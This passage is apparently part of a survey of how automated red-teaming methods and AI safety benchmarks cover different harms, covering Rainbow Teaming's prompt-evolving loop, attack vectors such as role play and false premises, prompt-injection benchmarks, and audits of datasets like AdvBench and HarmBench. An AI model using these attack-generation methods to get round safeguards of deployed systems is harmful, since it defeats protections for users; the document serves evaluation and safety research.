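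However, both novelty rewards compare text with text, and neither uses a list of harms. Requests for help with the same fraud can each mention a different product, victim or country, and each earns some novelty reward. The embedding measure is better than counting shared words because it can detect a change of subject. But it gives no special credit for reaching a neglected harm rather than a new setting for a familiar one.

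The success reward also limits what the search can find. Hong and colleagues used classifiers for hate speech and toxic language, so exploration was rewarded only within that area. When they attacked a version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained to avoid toxic replies, they found 196 prompts whose replies the classifier marked as toxic. The classifier rated one of their printed examples 94% likely to be toxic, though it is a polite reply explaining that a language model cannot become a doctor. Another denies that college football is a real sport. These replies are odd or wrong but hardly toxic, so some of the search seems to have gone into finding new mistakes in the classifier.

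Later results with diversity rewards are mixed. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that an extra reward for diversity sometimes made the attacker both more varied and more successful on unfamiliar goals. In other runs, training became unstable and the attacker performed very poorly. Without the extra reward, the trained attackers' successful prompts were on average slightly less varied than those of the untrained model.

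*PIPETTE* (2026), a study of attacks that plant hidden instructions in material an AI agent reads, found that attackers could satisfy a diversity reward by rewording a few strategies. Its remedy is to record the strategies that have worked and reward successful attacks that use new ones. A team looking for new harms would similarly have to reward new harms, so it would need a way to tell one harm from another.

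### Keeping the best prompt in each cell of a grid

A second remedy is to supply those distinctions in advance. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses a quality-diversity search, which looks for many good solutions of different kinds rather than a single best one. The search fills a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt, such as a role-play request about criminal planning.

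The search repeats the following steps, usually 2,000 times:

1. Pick any prompt from the grid as a parent, and pick a different cell as the destination. Cells with weak prompts are more likely destinations.
2. Have a language model rewrite the parent twice, once to fit the new risk category and once to fit the new style.
3. Discard the result if its wording is too close to the parent's.
4. Send the new prompt to the target model, and have a judge model compare the reply with the reply to the prompt already in that cell.
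5. Keep whichever prompt drew the more unsafe reply.

Prompts compete separately in each of the grid's 100 cells, so a very successful prompt can win its own cell but cannot take over the collection through repetition. About 92% of the prompts in the final grids succeeded against two Llama models, and 98% succeeded against two models with weaker safeguards.

Without step 3, the success rate against Llama 2 rose to 99%, but Self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1 because the search reused nearly the same effective prompts in many cells. All 100 cells were still full, so measuring coverage by counting occupied cells would have missed this repetition.

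The judge only compares how unsafe the replies are, so a prompt could win its cell with a reply that belongs in another category. Samvelyan and colleagues checked for this with Llama Guard, a classifier that counted a success only if the reply violated the category of the prompt's own cell. By this measure, the success rate against Llama 2 was 95% on a held-out set of prompts, so replies in the wrong category were probably not a serious problem there.

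The grid's list of risks is a taxonomy that the researchers expanded from Llama Guard's categories. A harm missing from the list has no cell for prompts about it, so the method is top-down with respect to harm by the definition used here, even though it evolves the wording freely. The even spread of prompts across risks comes from the grid rather than the rewriting model. The researchers choose each prompt's cell before writing it because the model "could otherwise neglect entire categories".

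*RainbowPlus* (2025) extended the method by letting each cell hold several prompts. It also took its axes from Llama Guard's taxonomy. The original researchers generated their starting prompts from the risk categories, but this version starts with 100 prompts sampled from each of several existing red-teaming datasets. The grid still controls how many cells each harm gets, but the prompts within each cell are derived from prompts in the older datasets and may keep some of the same scenarios.

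Building on old prompts can help coverage when a separate rule determines which categories the new ones must fill. When Samvelyan and colleagues used a grid to search for difficult trivia questions, rewriting earlier questions filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% when the model wrote each question from scratch.

### How reused sets pass on their harms

Much red-teaming research is about attack methods, and researchers need a list of harmful requests to test a new one. They usually reuse an existing list. The method changes how each request is phrased but not the harm in it.

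AdvBench, a set of harmful requests from 2023, is a common choice, and Tava was still using it in November 2026. Each of Tava's three training runs produced 36,864 attacks, 384 for each of 96 AdvBench requests. Despite their number, the attacks cannot cover any harm that those 96 requests leave out.

Reuse can also drop whole categories of harm. Tava prepared a second test set from HarmBench, a benchmark published in 2024, but excluded its chemical and biological category, which reduced the set from 200 requests to 172. There are good reasons not to train a machine to extract such information, but the resulting test set has no requests about one of the most severe kinds of harm.

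Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed researchers about how and why they make these decisions. The team searched two public platforms for red-teaming datasets and papers, ranked the people behind them by downloads, citations and similar signs of influence, and invited 76. The 22 who accepted spoke for 40 to 60 minutes each. Fifteen were PhD students, and only three worked in industry. Ten had reused a dataset, but that number can't be used to estimate how common reuse is, because the team deliberately invited equal numbers of people who built datasets and people who reused them.

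Some of those reasons had little to do with which harms a dataset covered. Two practitioners said that few datasets were available at the time. Another chose a dataset because earlier papers had used it, which allowed a fair comparison with their results. This is sensible for comparing two methods of attack, but it also keeps an old selection of harms in use, since anyone who switches to a broader set gives up the comparison.

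Two users of popular prompt sets found them repetitive. One said that many AdvBench prompts differed only superficially. The other said that most entries in BeaverTails, a 2023 dataset with questions in 14 harm categories, restated the same harmful actions. These are impressions rather than counts, but if they are right, even the number of prompts in a category overstates how thoroughly a set tests it.

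Automatic filters can narrow a set further. One practitioner used OpenAI's moderation tool to find adversarial prompts in collections of real conversations, then kept only those that had drawn a reply Llama Guard classified as harmful. A harm that either tool failed to detect would therefore be missing from the set. Another practitioner scored replies with a classifier based on the Facebook conversations, and acknowledged having "inherited" that project's definition of toxicity. Perez and colleagues had trained their classifier on the same conversations, so the crowdworkers' four types of offensive language have shaped at least two later projects.

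People also remove categories by hand. One practitioner deleted 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because their labels did not match the practitioner's understanding of a copyright violation. The objection may well have been right, but deleting the prompts removed copyright from the test, which correcting the labels would have avoided. Two interviewees, including this practitioner, found it hard to say whether a chatbot that supplies a pop song's lyrics has broken the law. Harms with such unclear boundaries are especially likely to be removed this way because they are the hardest to label.

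Collecting fresh prompts avoids inheriting an old dataset's skew, but the new prompts still reflect where they came from. One practitioner, who wanted to assess safety and bias systematically, fixed 22 categories in advance and ran sessions in Spanish and Basque. With the categories already set, this practitioner could look for an empty one and write prompts to fill it. Another practitioner gathered posts from an online forum where people discussed how to "tame" a humanlike social chatbot, then sorted the interactions into six types. Those types could only describe what the forum's users had already tried.

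## How uneven are existing prompt collections?

Several teams have reclassified the prompts in published test sets to measure how evenly they cover different harms. All found uneven coverage, but they disagree about which harms are scarce because they used different test sets and different lists of categories.

### Ten datasets sorted into 44 topics

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 3,656 prompts from ten earlier safety datasets. Its taxonomy of 44 topics merges the datasets' own categories and breaks up vague ones such as "illegal activities". GPT-4 then assigned each prompt to one of the 44 topics, or to "Others" if it was unsure.

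System intrusion, fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes were heavily overrepresented in the prompts, while self-harm, crimes against animals and violations involving personal information were heavily underrepresented. Fraud had about three times as many prompts as self-harm.

An even split would have given each topic about 83 prompts. The team wanted only ten good ones per topic for its own benchmark, but after it removed duplicates and low-quality prompts, many topics had fewer than ten left, even with ten datasets combined. This shortage may be a better sign of a long tail than the ratio of fraud to self-harm prompts.

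We don't know how accurately GPT-4 sorted the prompts. It was given only the list of topics, with no sorted examples. Xie and colleagues collected more than 7,000 human judgements of whether models had refused a request, but these didn't check whether GPT-4 had chosen the right topic. Sorting errors matter most for small topics. If a topic really has 20 prompts and GPT-4 wrongly assigns it 1% of the other 3,636, it gains about 36 prompts and appears almost three times its true size. Errors like this would make small topics look better covered than they are, while errors in the other direction could leave a topic with no prompts.

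We also can't tell from the audit whether human authors caused the skew, because the pool mixes human and machine writing. According to Xie and colleagues, people wrote HarmBench and the smaller SimpleSafetyTests by hand. An uncensored version of the language model Vicuna generated AdvBench, and a jailbroken ChatGPT (one tricked into ignoring its safety training) generated MaliciousInstruct. GPT-4 wrote the prompts in Do-Not-Answer, and people then edited and filtered them. Even these origins are uncertain, since Zhang and colleagues list AdvBench as human-written.

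The pool also includes datasets built top-down. HEx-PHI, one of the ten datasets, has 330 prompts for 11 categories, or 30 per category on average, and MaliciousInstruct has 100 prompts for ten kinds of malicious request. Sets like these can be balanced across their own categories and still be uneven in a finer taxonomy. For example, if a set has 30 prompts on "illegal activity" and 20 of them concern fraud, the category has as many prompts as the others but leaves out most crimes. The audit therefore measures how uneven the prompts available to researchers in 2024 were, whether they were produced top-down or bottom-up.

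When the ten datasets are pooled, larger ones count for more and one dataset's prompts can fill another's gaps. A researcher who used only one of the ten therefore probably had a more uneven set of prompts than the pool.

### The self-harm prompts in BeaverTails

Zhang and colleagues looked for unevenness within a single category, self-harm in the BeaverTails dataset. *BeaverTails* (2023), the paper that introduced the dataset, explains that the prompts build on Anthropic's red-teaming data. They therefore partly reflect the choices of Anthropic's crowdworkers, who also wrote relatively little about self-harm.

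BeaverTails had 148 self-harm prompts. Zhang and colleagues count 16,851 unique prompts in the dataset, so if the 148 are all of its self-harm prompts, they make up about 0.9% of the total. If the prompts were divided equally among the dataset's 14 categories, each would have about 1,200.

Zhang and colleagues support their claim that bottom-up collections are uneven by citing the dataset's own chart of its categories. The chart is harder to interpret than it looks because the labels apply to question-answer pairs, one pair can have several labels, and part of the chart shows only pairs that annotators considered unsafe. A harm that many people asked about could therefore look rare because the model answered those questions safely.

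The team sorted the 148 prompts again by its own finer taxonomy, using keyword matching and manual review. This taxonomy divides self-harm into physical harm, emotional harm and risky behaviours, with 89 specific entries across the three. Most of the prompts fell under a few entries, such as suicide. Emotional harm, which includes guilt, loneliness and hopelessness, was nearly absent. The team's own test set had about 10,000 self-harm prompts, spread evenly over the taxonomy.

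Part of this contrast comes from size alone. If each of the 148 prompts were equally likely to fall under any of the 89 entries, the expected number of entries with no prompt would be

89 × (1 − 1/89)¹⁴⁸ ≈ 17

Even an unbiased set of 148 prompts would miss about a fifth of the list, while 10,000 prompts would average about 112 per entry. A fairer comparison would draw 148 prompts at random from the 10,000 and count the entries they covered. That count should be about 72, and BeaverTails would show a skew only if its count were well below that.

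The choice of taxonomy also favours the newer set. Zhang and colleagues had a model write prompts for the entries on their own list, so the set was bound to look evenly spread when they measured it against that list. Some entries are also nearly the same, such as "suicide" and "suicide attempts", or "hopelessness" and "overwhelming feelings of hopelessness". A person sorting older prompts would naturally put similar ones under one entry and leave the other empty, which makes the older set look more concentrated than it is.

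Neither objection explains why almost no prompts cover emotional harm, which accounts for 30 of the 89 entries. If the 148 prompts were spread evenly across the entries, about 50 would cover emotional harm, and a count near zero would almost never occur by chance.

The explanation may be a difference in definitions. The team examined only prompts that BeaverTails had labelled as self-harm, and BeaverTails' annotators may not have given that label to messages about guilt or loneliness. Such prompts could be elsewhere in the dataset, under another label or none, and a search of all 16,851 prompts would show whether they are. If they are missing, the gap is worth filling, because a chatbot that responds well to an openly suicidal message could still respond badly to a user who describes only hopelessness.

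### Three benchmarks compared with laws and company policies

A list of harms from outside the research field avoids some of these problems. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a taxonomy based on eight government regulations from the European Union, the United States and China, and on 16 policies from nine AI companies. The taxonomy has four levels, with 314 specific risks at the bottom and 45 broader categories one level up. The paper compares three existing benchmarks with the 45 categories. The prompt counts in the table come from Xie and colleagues.

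| Benchmark | Prompts | Categories covered | Categories omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI | 330 | 23 (51%) | 22 |
| HarmBench | 510 | 12 (27%) | 33 |
| SALAD-Bench | about 21,000 | 32 (71%) | 13 |

Larger prompt collections did not reliably cover more categories. HarmBench is larger than HEx-PHI but covers about half as many categories, partly because it focuses on catastrophic risks. SALAD-Bench has over 60 times as many prompts as HEx-PHI but covers only nine more categories.

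SALAD-Bench combines eight public datasets, including AdvBench, Do-Not-Answer and Anthropic's crowdworker conversations. The combined set was still missing thirteen categories, so the datasets must have had many of the same gaps. A team that merges every available dataset to cover rare risk categories will probably find some still missing too.

At least eight categories were absent from all three benchmarks:

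- automated decision-making, such as deciding whether someone qualifies for a loan
- non-consensual nudity
- deterring people from taking part in democracy
- disrupting social order
- unfair market practices
- sowing division
- two categories of discrimination based on protected characteristics

Of the 45 categories, 21 appeared in at most one of the benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues were most concerned about automated decision-making, which regulators in all three jurisdictions address. A request to assess a loan application sounds like ordinary office work, so people writing test prompts freely would seldom think of it.

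The absence of discrimination is surprising, since Xie and colleagues found social stereotypes among the most common topics. Discrimination is probably absent because the regulatory taxonomy has a separate category for hate speech. A prompt asking for a prejudiced joke could go there, leaving the discrimination categories for requests to treat people unequally. The boundary of self-harm also varies between papers. Zeng and colleagues group eating disorders with suicide and self-injury, while Xie and colleagues give a request to promote eating disorders as their example of a separate topic, unhealthy behaviours. Moving such prompts between categories would change how scarce self-harm appears.

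Laws and policies aren't a neutral measure of harm either, because they list what governments and companies want to restrict. "Disrupting social order", for example, could cover peaceful protest, and a benchmark designer might reasonably leave it out. A benchmark that lacks a category can't be used to show compliance with the corresponding rule, but it doesn't necessarily miss a serious harm.

The headline percentages are generous in one respect, because they count a category as covered even if only one prompt addresses it. HEx-PHI could cover all 314 specific risks only if nearly every one of its 330 prompts addressed a different risk. The team also charted how each benchmark's prompts were distributed and found all three distributions skewed.

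This audit is also not fully independent of the one by Xie and colleagues, because Yi Zeng, Ruoxi Jia and Bo Li worked on both. Each team was introducing a new benchmark that filled the gaps it had found, which gave it a reason to choose categories that competing benchmarks lacked. The categories here do at least come from public documents that anyone can check.

### Grouping prompts by meaning

Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, tried to avoid choosing a taxonomy at all. They took prompts from five benchmarks: AEGIS 2.0, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails, AILuminate and one from the company GretelAI. None of these was in the pool of ten datasets that Xie and colleagues sorted. The method had four steps:

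1. A small language model turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. A program called UMAP squeezed the embeddings onto a two-dimensional map, keeping similar prompts close together.
3. The k-means algorithm divided the map into clusters.
4. GPT-4 read four prompts from each cluster and gave the cluster a name.

The team settled on six clusters, whose subjects included hate, suicide and self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy and criminal planning. GretelAI's prompts concentrated on privacy and WildGuardMix's on self-harm, so a harm that was scarce in one group of datasets was prominent in another.

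To judge how distinct the clusters were, the team used the silhouette score. For each prompt it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the prompt's average distance from the others in its cluster and b is its average distance from those in the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means that the prompt clearly belongs where it is, 0 means that it lies on a border, and a negative score means that it is closer to another cluster. The average was 0.470. A prompt with exactly that score is about half as far from its own cluster as from the next one (a/b = 0.53). The clusters are therefore real groupings on the map, but they have blurred edges.

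The score probably makes the method look better than it is. The team tried different embedding models, distance measures and ways of drawing the map, then chose a combination with one of the highest scores. It also calculated distances on the map itself, which was made with UMAP, a method that tends to pull groups apart. The number of clusters was partly a judgement. The silhouette score was highest at six and a second method gave five, and the team chose six because an existing taxonomy led it to expect more.

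The paper's 85% confidence level is easy to misread as confidence in the six clusters. It actually comes from the calculation of how many prompts to sample:

n = 2(z_α + z_β)² / d²

Here d is the smallest difference between benchmarks that the team wanted to detect, set at 0.5 standard deviations. The value of z_α depends on the accepted risk of a false alarm, and z_β on the risk of missing a real difference. At 85% confidence, the false-alarm risk is 15% instead of the usual 5%. At that level, comparing five benchmarks across six clusters (30 comparisons) would produce four or five apparent differences by chance alone.

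Bennion and colleagues accepted this risk so that they could include smaller benchmarks, since a looser standard needs fewer prompts. They report needing 109 prompts per cluster, or 8,175 in total for up to 15 clusters and five benchmarks. The source of the 109 is unclear. With their inputs and a two-sided test, the formula gives about 42, and only about 63 at 95% confidence, so their sample was apparently large enough for the stricter standard.

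A more serious problem is that k-means tends to absorb small categories. It places the cluster centres so as to minimise the total squared distance

Σ ‖x − μ(x)‖²

where x is a prompt's position and μ(x) is the centre of its cluster. Every prompt adds to the total, so a large category influences the result much more than a small one.

For example, a collection might have 1,000 prompts about a common harm spread evenly along a line from −1 to 1, and ten prompts about a rare harm all at 4. Suppose the algorithm can make two clusters. If the rare harm gets its own cluster, the total squared distance from prompts to their cluster centers is about 333. If the common harm is cut in half and the rare prompts are grouped with the nearer half, the total is only about 203, so the algorithm favors the second arrangement. The rare harm then makes up only 2% of its cluster. With 50 rare prompts instead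 of ten, the second arrangement's total would be about 640, and the rare harm would get its own cluster.

The other steps favour large categories too. The silhouette score is an average over prompts, so a poor fit for a handful of them hardly lowers it. GPT-4 named each cluster from only four prompts, although a cluster contained well over 1,000 on average. Clustering is therefore a poor way to find rare categories, though it can show where most of the prompts are.

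The method also reintroduced a taxonomy at the end, when GPT-4 chose the names from the categories of AEGIS 2.0, one of the five benchmarks under study. GPT-4 could answer "Other" but never did.

Finally, prompt length may explain some of the apparent differences in subject. GretelAI and WildGuardMix, the two benchmarks that stood out for their subjects, had median prompt lengths of over 700 characters, compared with 55 to 136 for the other three. Long prompts usually set a scene, and the embeddings may reflect the scene or the style as well as the harm. The team recognised this possibility but did not repeat the clustering with prompts of similar length.

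### Counting attacks instead of harms

Security researchers have instead audited benchmarks by which attacks they include. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) collected attacks from 932 papers and organised them into a taxonomy with 507 leaves, the most specific entries. They then placed the leaves in a grid whose four rows are the attacker's goals: getting harmful output, hijacking the model's tools, stealing information and disrupting the service. The six columns are techniques, such as persuasion, disguising the request, or hiding instructions in outside material the model reads.

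They checked three benchmarks against the 24 cells. HarmBench covered four cells, all in the row for harmful output. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test AI agents with hidden instructions of this kind, covered two others. The total is six of 24 cells, or 25%, which the team calls an upper limit because HarmBench covers two of its cells only partly. Three more benchmarks, including AdvBench, added no new cells.

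Iyer and colleagues describe the three main benchmarks as having no cells in common, but in their table InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells. HarmBench shares no cells with either.

The team also reports that coverage would be about 80% if it were measured by leaves instead of cells. This is because the leaves are very unevenly distributed. HarmBench's four cells contain 78, 108, 125 and 53 leaves, and the two agent benchmarks' cells contain 45 and none, for a total of 409 out of 507. Most of the uncovered cells have fewer than 15 leaves each, so they have little effect on the percentage.

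One can calculate several other percentages from the same grid.

| Unit of counting | Covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cells, full coverage only | 4 of 24 | 17% |
| Cells, including partial coverage | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| Targets with at least one covered cell | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Leaves located in covered cells | 409 of 507 | 81% |
| Techniques with at least one covered cell | 5 of 6 | 83% |

All five figures describe the same three benchmarks, so a coverage percentage means little unless we know what it counts. The 81% figure counts every leaf in a cell as covered once a benchmark tests anything in that cell, so it isn't the share of known attacks that the benchmarks test. For example, HarmBench includes 18 attack methods, so it can test at most 18 of the 364 leaves in its four cells, or about 5%.

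Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells, arguing that the number of leaves reflects how much researchers have studied an attack rather than how dangerous it is. This is a good reason to distrust the 81%, but giving every cell equal weight is also a choice. Five of the 24 cells have no leaves because the team found no attacks that belonged there. None of the six benchmarks tests attacks that disrupt the service, such as making a model run up huge computing costs, or attacks on the model's internal workings. This finding is more reliable because it doesn't depend on how the cells are weighted.

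Writing more prompts can't fill some of these gaps. Testing for disruption means measuring cost and delay, and testing attacks on a model's internals requires access to them. The grid also doesn't classify prompts by subject, so HarmBench's prompts all belong in one row even though they range from harassment to chemical weapons. A benchmark could therefore fill every cell of the grid and still cover only fraud.

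### Forty benchmarks for AI agents

AI agents can send emails, run code and spend money, so they can cause harms that a chatbot can't. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) examined 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. For each of ten risks, they counted the benchmarks explicitly designed to test it. Some benchmarks count towards more than one risk.

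| Risk | Benchmarks with this as a main aim |
|---|---|
| Interaction between several agents | 9 |
| Memory and stored information | 7 |
| Autonomy and loss of human control | 6 |
| Privacy | 6 |
| Instructions hidden in outside data | 5 |
| Misuse of tools | 5 |
| Harmful requests from users | 4 |
| Pursuing a goal in unacceptable ways | 4 |
| Effects on the physical or wider environment | 3 |
| Robustness and reliability | 0 |

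Agent benchmarks emphasize different harms than chatbot datasets do. Only four focus mainly on harmful user requests, the standard subject of chatbot datasets, while six focus mainly on privacy. A harm that is rarely tested in one field can be well covered in another.

Robustness failures here include acting on invented information, letting an early mistake spread through a long task, and behaving safely in one situation but not in an equivalent one. Seven benchmarks touch on robustness, but it is not a main aim of any of them. Li and colleagues may have found no benchmark with that aim partly because they excluded from their search those that measure only how well agents perform tasks, some of which could reveal the same mistakes.

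Even categories with many benchmarks can have gaps. All nine benchmarks on interacting agents use sandboxes (isolated test environments) with a limited set of tools, and none tests whether one agent's failure spreads through a whole system. Seven benchmarks cover memory, and the six devoted to it all concern outside interference, such as planting false information. None covers cases where an agent, without any attacker, loses a safety instruction when it shortens its record of a long task.

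The table counts each benchmark once, though benchmarks vary widely in size. A benchmark with 5,874 scenarios on dangerous tendencies counts the same as one with 40 scenarios on agents that break rules to meet targets.

The first author assigned the risks alone. Three language models then reviewed the results and suggested no change to 99.1% of the entries, but they had seen the author's decisions first. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this figure probably overstates the reliability of the coding and that the models' review is no substitute for a second person working independently.

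They also ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks and compared the rankings, to test whether the choice of benchmark matters. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four unrelated ones. W was 0.10, so a model that looked safe on one benchmark was no more likely than chance to look safe on the others. The four benchmarks cover three different risks, but they also differ in their scoring and test environments, so the disagreement may not come from the risks themselves. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model's results on a well-tested risk will carry over to an untested one.

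## How does generation from a taxonomy work?

To generate prompts from a taxonomy, a team needs a list of harms long enough to include the neglected ones and a procedure that turns every entry into usable test cases. Even a long list helps little if the model writes most of its prompts about a few entries. The main systems differ in where the list comes from and in how much of the prompt writing humans do or check.

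### Building the list in HARM

Zhang and colleagues call their system HARM, short for Holistic Automated Red Teaming. They began with eight broad categories drawn from earlier literature and their own use of language models. Each category divides into axes, each axis into buckets, and each bucket into descriptors, the specific terms at the bottom. In the earlier privacy example, "online tracking" is an axis, "data brokers" is a bucket, and "data reselling" is a descriptor in that bucket.

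| Category | Axes | Buckets | Descriptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | 12 | 78 | 562 |
| Crime and illegality | 10 | 35 | 409 |
| High-stakes professional advice | 6 | 27 | 342 |
| Environmental and social ethics | 8 | 30 | 235 |
| Misinformation | 16 | 50 | 193 |
| Unethical but legal behaviour | 12 | 31 | 186 |
| Harm to oneself or others | 2 | 6 | 165 |
| Privacy | 5 | 17 | 163 |
| Total | 71 | 274 | 2,255 |

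The three-level structure comes from HolisticBias, a collection of nearly 600 terms for people, such as "Gen-Z". Eric Michael Smith and colleagues published it in 2022 to test models for prejudice. Zhang and colleagues used that collection as their bias category. For the other seven categories, they asked GPT-4 to produce similar lists and refined the results over several rounds. They found GPT-4 very good at naming related concepts when given a topic.

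The crowdworkers had trouble thinking of unfamiliar harms. GPT-4 helps with this because it can list dozens of ways to invade someone's privacy in seconds, whereas a person may stop after five or six. But people chose the eight broad categories and GPT-4 only filled them in, so it wasn't asked to suggest a ninth.

The team checked its taxonomy against those of other datasets. Twelve of the 14 categories in BeaverTails had a direct counterpart, and the other two had related entries. The comparison can't reveal harms that both taxonomies leave out.

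### Six ways of asking

The same harm can come up in a blunt question or a subtle one, so Zhang and colleagues also defined six attack vectors. They took the idea from the human red teaming of Meta's Llama 2 model. Their examples come from different harm categories and include the following subjects.

| Attack vector | How it works | Subject of an example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Asks plainly | Whether 5G helped to spread COVID-19 |
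| Implicit | Hints at a risky situation | A user in despair who doesn't mention suicide |
| Realistic | Adds a detailed everyday setting | Betraying colleagues on a project |
| Role play | Gives the model a character | A marketer tempted to buy personal data |
| False premise | Treats a distorted claim as given | Illegal downloading as normal behaviour |
| Dilemma | Demands a hard choice | Which of two patients should get an organ |

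The researchers wrote the instructions for each attack vector by hand and adapted them to each harm category. If every pairing has its own template, there are 48 templates. The template for crime and role play has the writing model act as a red-team tester. It lists five strategies, such as speaking as a frequent victim of scams, each with a sample question, followed by ten topics and an instruction to write ten questions.

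Combining 2,255 descriptors with six attack vectors gives 13,530 pairs. The finished set has 128,766 questions, an average of about 9.5 per pair. Writing that many by hand would be too expensive, but the team had to write only the templates.

### The sampling algorithm

The templates also need seed prompts as examples. Zhang and colleagues searched the Anthropic crowdworkers' attacks for each descriptor and used the matching questions as seeds. When no attack matched, GPT-4 wrote a seed. The crowdworkers' attacks therefore still influence how the new questions sound, but they no longer determine how many questions each harm gets.

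For one category and one attack vector, the procedure in plain pseudocode is:

```
questions = empty list
triples   = every (axis, bucket, descriptor) in the category

repeat until there are enough questions:
    examples = pick some seed questions
    topics   = pick some triples, favouring those used least so far
    prompt   = template + examples + topics
    new      = send prompt to GPT-3.5 and split its reply into questions
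    add new to questions
    add new to the seed questions
```

The important line is the one that picks the topics. The paper explains that the chance of picking a triple depends on how the questions written so far are distributed, but it gives no formula. A simple rule with this effect, offered here only as an illustration, gives each triple a weight of

w = 1 / (1 + number of times used)

and divides each weight by the total to get a probability. Suppose three descriptors already have 6, 3 and 1 questions.

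| Times used | Weight | Chance of coming next |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/7 ≈ 0.143 | 16% |
| 3 | 1/4 = 0.250 | 28% |
| 1 | 1/2 = 0.500 | 56% |

Without the weights, each descriptor would have a 33% chance. If the program picks the third one, its count rises to 2 and its chance of being picked again falls to 46%. The counts therefore tend to even out. Training an attacker on its successes has the opposite effect, because each success makes the same kind of question more likely.

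The weighting spreads questions more evenly across descriptors, but random picking from a complete list would already leave few descriptors badly short. A whole run has 128,766 questions on 2,255 descriptors, an average of 57 per descriptor. If the program ignored past use and picked descriptors at random, the counts would have a standard deviation of about √57, or 7.5. With the illustrative weights, it would be about √(58/3), or 4.4.

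The weights matter more if some descriptors produce fewer usable questions. Suppose half the questions on one descriptor are unusable, perhaps because the writing model refuses to discuss it. Under random picking, that descriptor would end up with half as many questions as the others. With the weights, the program would pick it more often, and it would have about 71% as many (the square root of one half). A stronger weighting would close more of the gap.

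Zhang and colleagues ran the algorithm separately on each of the eight categories, so it evens out the number of questions per descriptor only within a category. The average number per descriptor still differs between categories.

The last line of the algorithm adds every new question to the seeds, so the examples increasingly come from GPT-3.5 itself. If a run starts with 500 seeds and produces 10,000 questions, GPT-3.5 will have written about 95% of the seeds by the end. In the bottom-up methods, this kind of feedback could change the subjects of the prompts. Here the program assigns the subject each time, so the main risk is less variety in wording and scenarios.

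Each question's label also comes from the triple that the program assigned, so the prompts don't need sorting afterwards. But the published algorithm doesn't check that GPT-3.5 wrote about the topic it was given. If the model wrote about a more familiar harm instead, the question would still carry the label of the rare one.

The questions were meant to open conversations. The researchers trained a second model to imitate the Anthropic crowdworkers and used it to continue each conversation for up to five rounds. For this test, they drew 2,000 questions from categories such as bias, crime and privacy, where the target models' safety had varied more. They did not name misinformation or professional advice among these categories. So even a team with a broad set of questions can narrow the range when it chooses which ones to run.

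### Setting the parameters in AART

HARM uses one large taxonomy for every model. Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues (2023) argue in *AART* (AI-Assisted Red-Teaming) that a single fixed taxonomy may not suit every application, since products have different policies, uses and users. In their method, designed for product teams at Google, developers set the parameters of the test and a model then fills in the combinations.

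The method has four stages:

1. The developers decide which dimensions matter, such as harms, kinds of text and regions, and ask a language model to list possible values for each.
2. They edit the lists and decide how many prompts each value should get.
3. The model writes prompts for combinations of values.
4. The developers review the prompts, which already carry labels for each dimension.

Radharapu and colleagues present the lack of a pre-existing taxonomy as an advantage of the method. The method is still top-down by the definition used here, because developers make a new, flat list of harms for each product before any prompts are generated.

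To demonstrate AART, the team imagined an English-language writing tool with users worldwide, whose developers mainly wanted to stop it from giving information about dangerous or illegal activities. They asked Google's PaLM model to list 100 harmful activities, 100 kinds of written text and the world's regions as the United Nations defines them. They left the lists unedited to show what the process produces on its own, though they consider human editing critical in real use.

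PaLM's lists contain mistakes that a person could fix in a few minutes. The list of harmful activities has about 70 different entries, including "circuses", "landfills" and "horse racing", and it has both "kidnapping" and "kidnappings". The list of kinds of text includes a sentence that PaLM wrote to introduce more examples.

The program then went through the activities one at a time, using each twice, with three kinds of text and three regions chosen at random. The model had to mention local places and people, and explain why each prompt was harmful and how it suited the region. AART therefore uses every activity, but not every combination of activity, text type and region. The lists allow roughly 135,000 combinations, so the 3,269 finished prompts could cover at most about 2.4% of them.

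### How AART compared with other datasets

The team counted how often the words on AART's three lists appeared in each dataset. The table gives matches per 100 prompts. RealToxicityPrompts consists of text from the web, and the prompts in the last two rows come from the same language model.

| Dataset | Prompts | Harmful activities | Kinds of text | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 4,291 | 10.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
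| Dinan and colleagues | 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Xu and colleagues | 2,361 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Ganguli and colleagues | 38,961 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Method adapted from Perez and colleagues | 3,899 | 21.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| AART | 3,269 | 38.4 | 14.8 | 41.0 |

AART had a large advantage in this comparison because the words came from its own lists. The human writers had different instructions and no reason to mention Micronesia or press releases. The figures support the researchers' point that a product team can't assume an old dataset will suit its product, but they don't show that AART's prompts are better in general.

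The most informative comparison is with the adapted method, in which the researchers told the model to ask about dangerous or illegal activities but gave it no list of activities, formats or regions. This version produced more than half as many matches for harmful activities as AART, but none for regions. A general instruction was enough to make the model ask about crime, but the model covered different parts of the world only when asked to.

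Keyword counts also miss many relevant prompts. A prompt about Rome, for example, concerns southern Europe but contains no word from the list of regions. The researchers read 120 AART prompts and found that 99.2% dealt with the assigned activity, 96.7% with the region and 85.0% with the kind of text. They judged 92.5% good enough to use. These results suggest that a capable model usually stays on the assigned subject. This offers some reassurance about HARM's unchecked labels, although PaLM and GPT-3.5 are different models and HARM's topics are much narrower.

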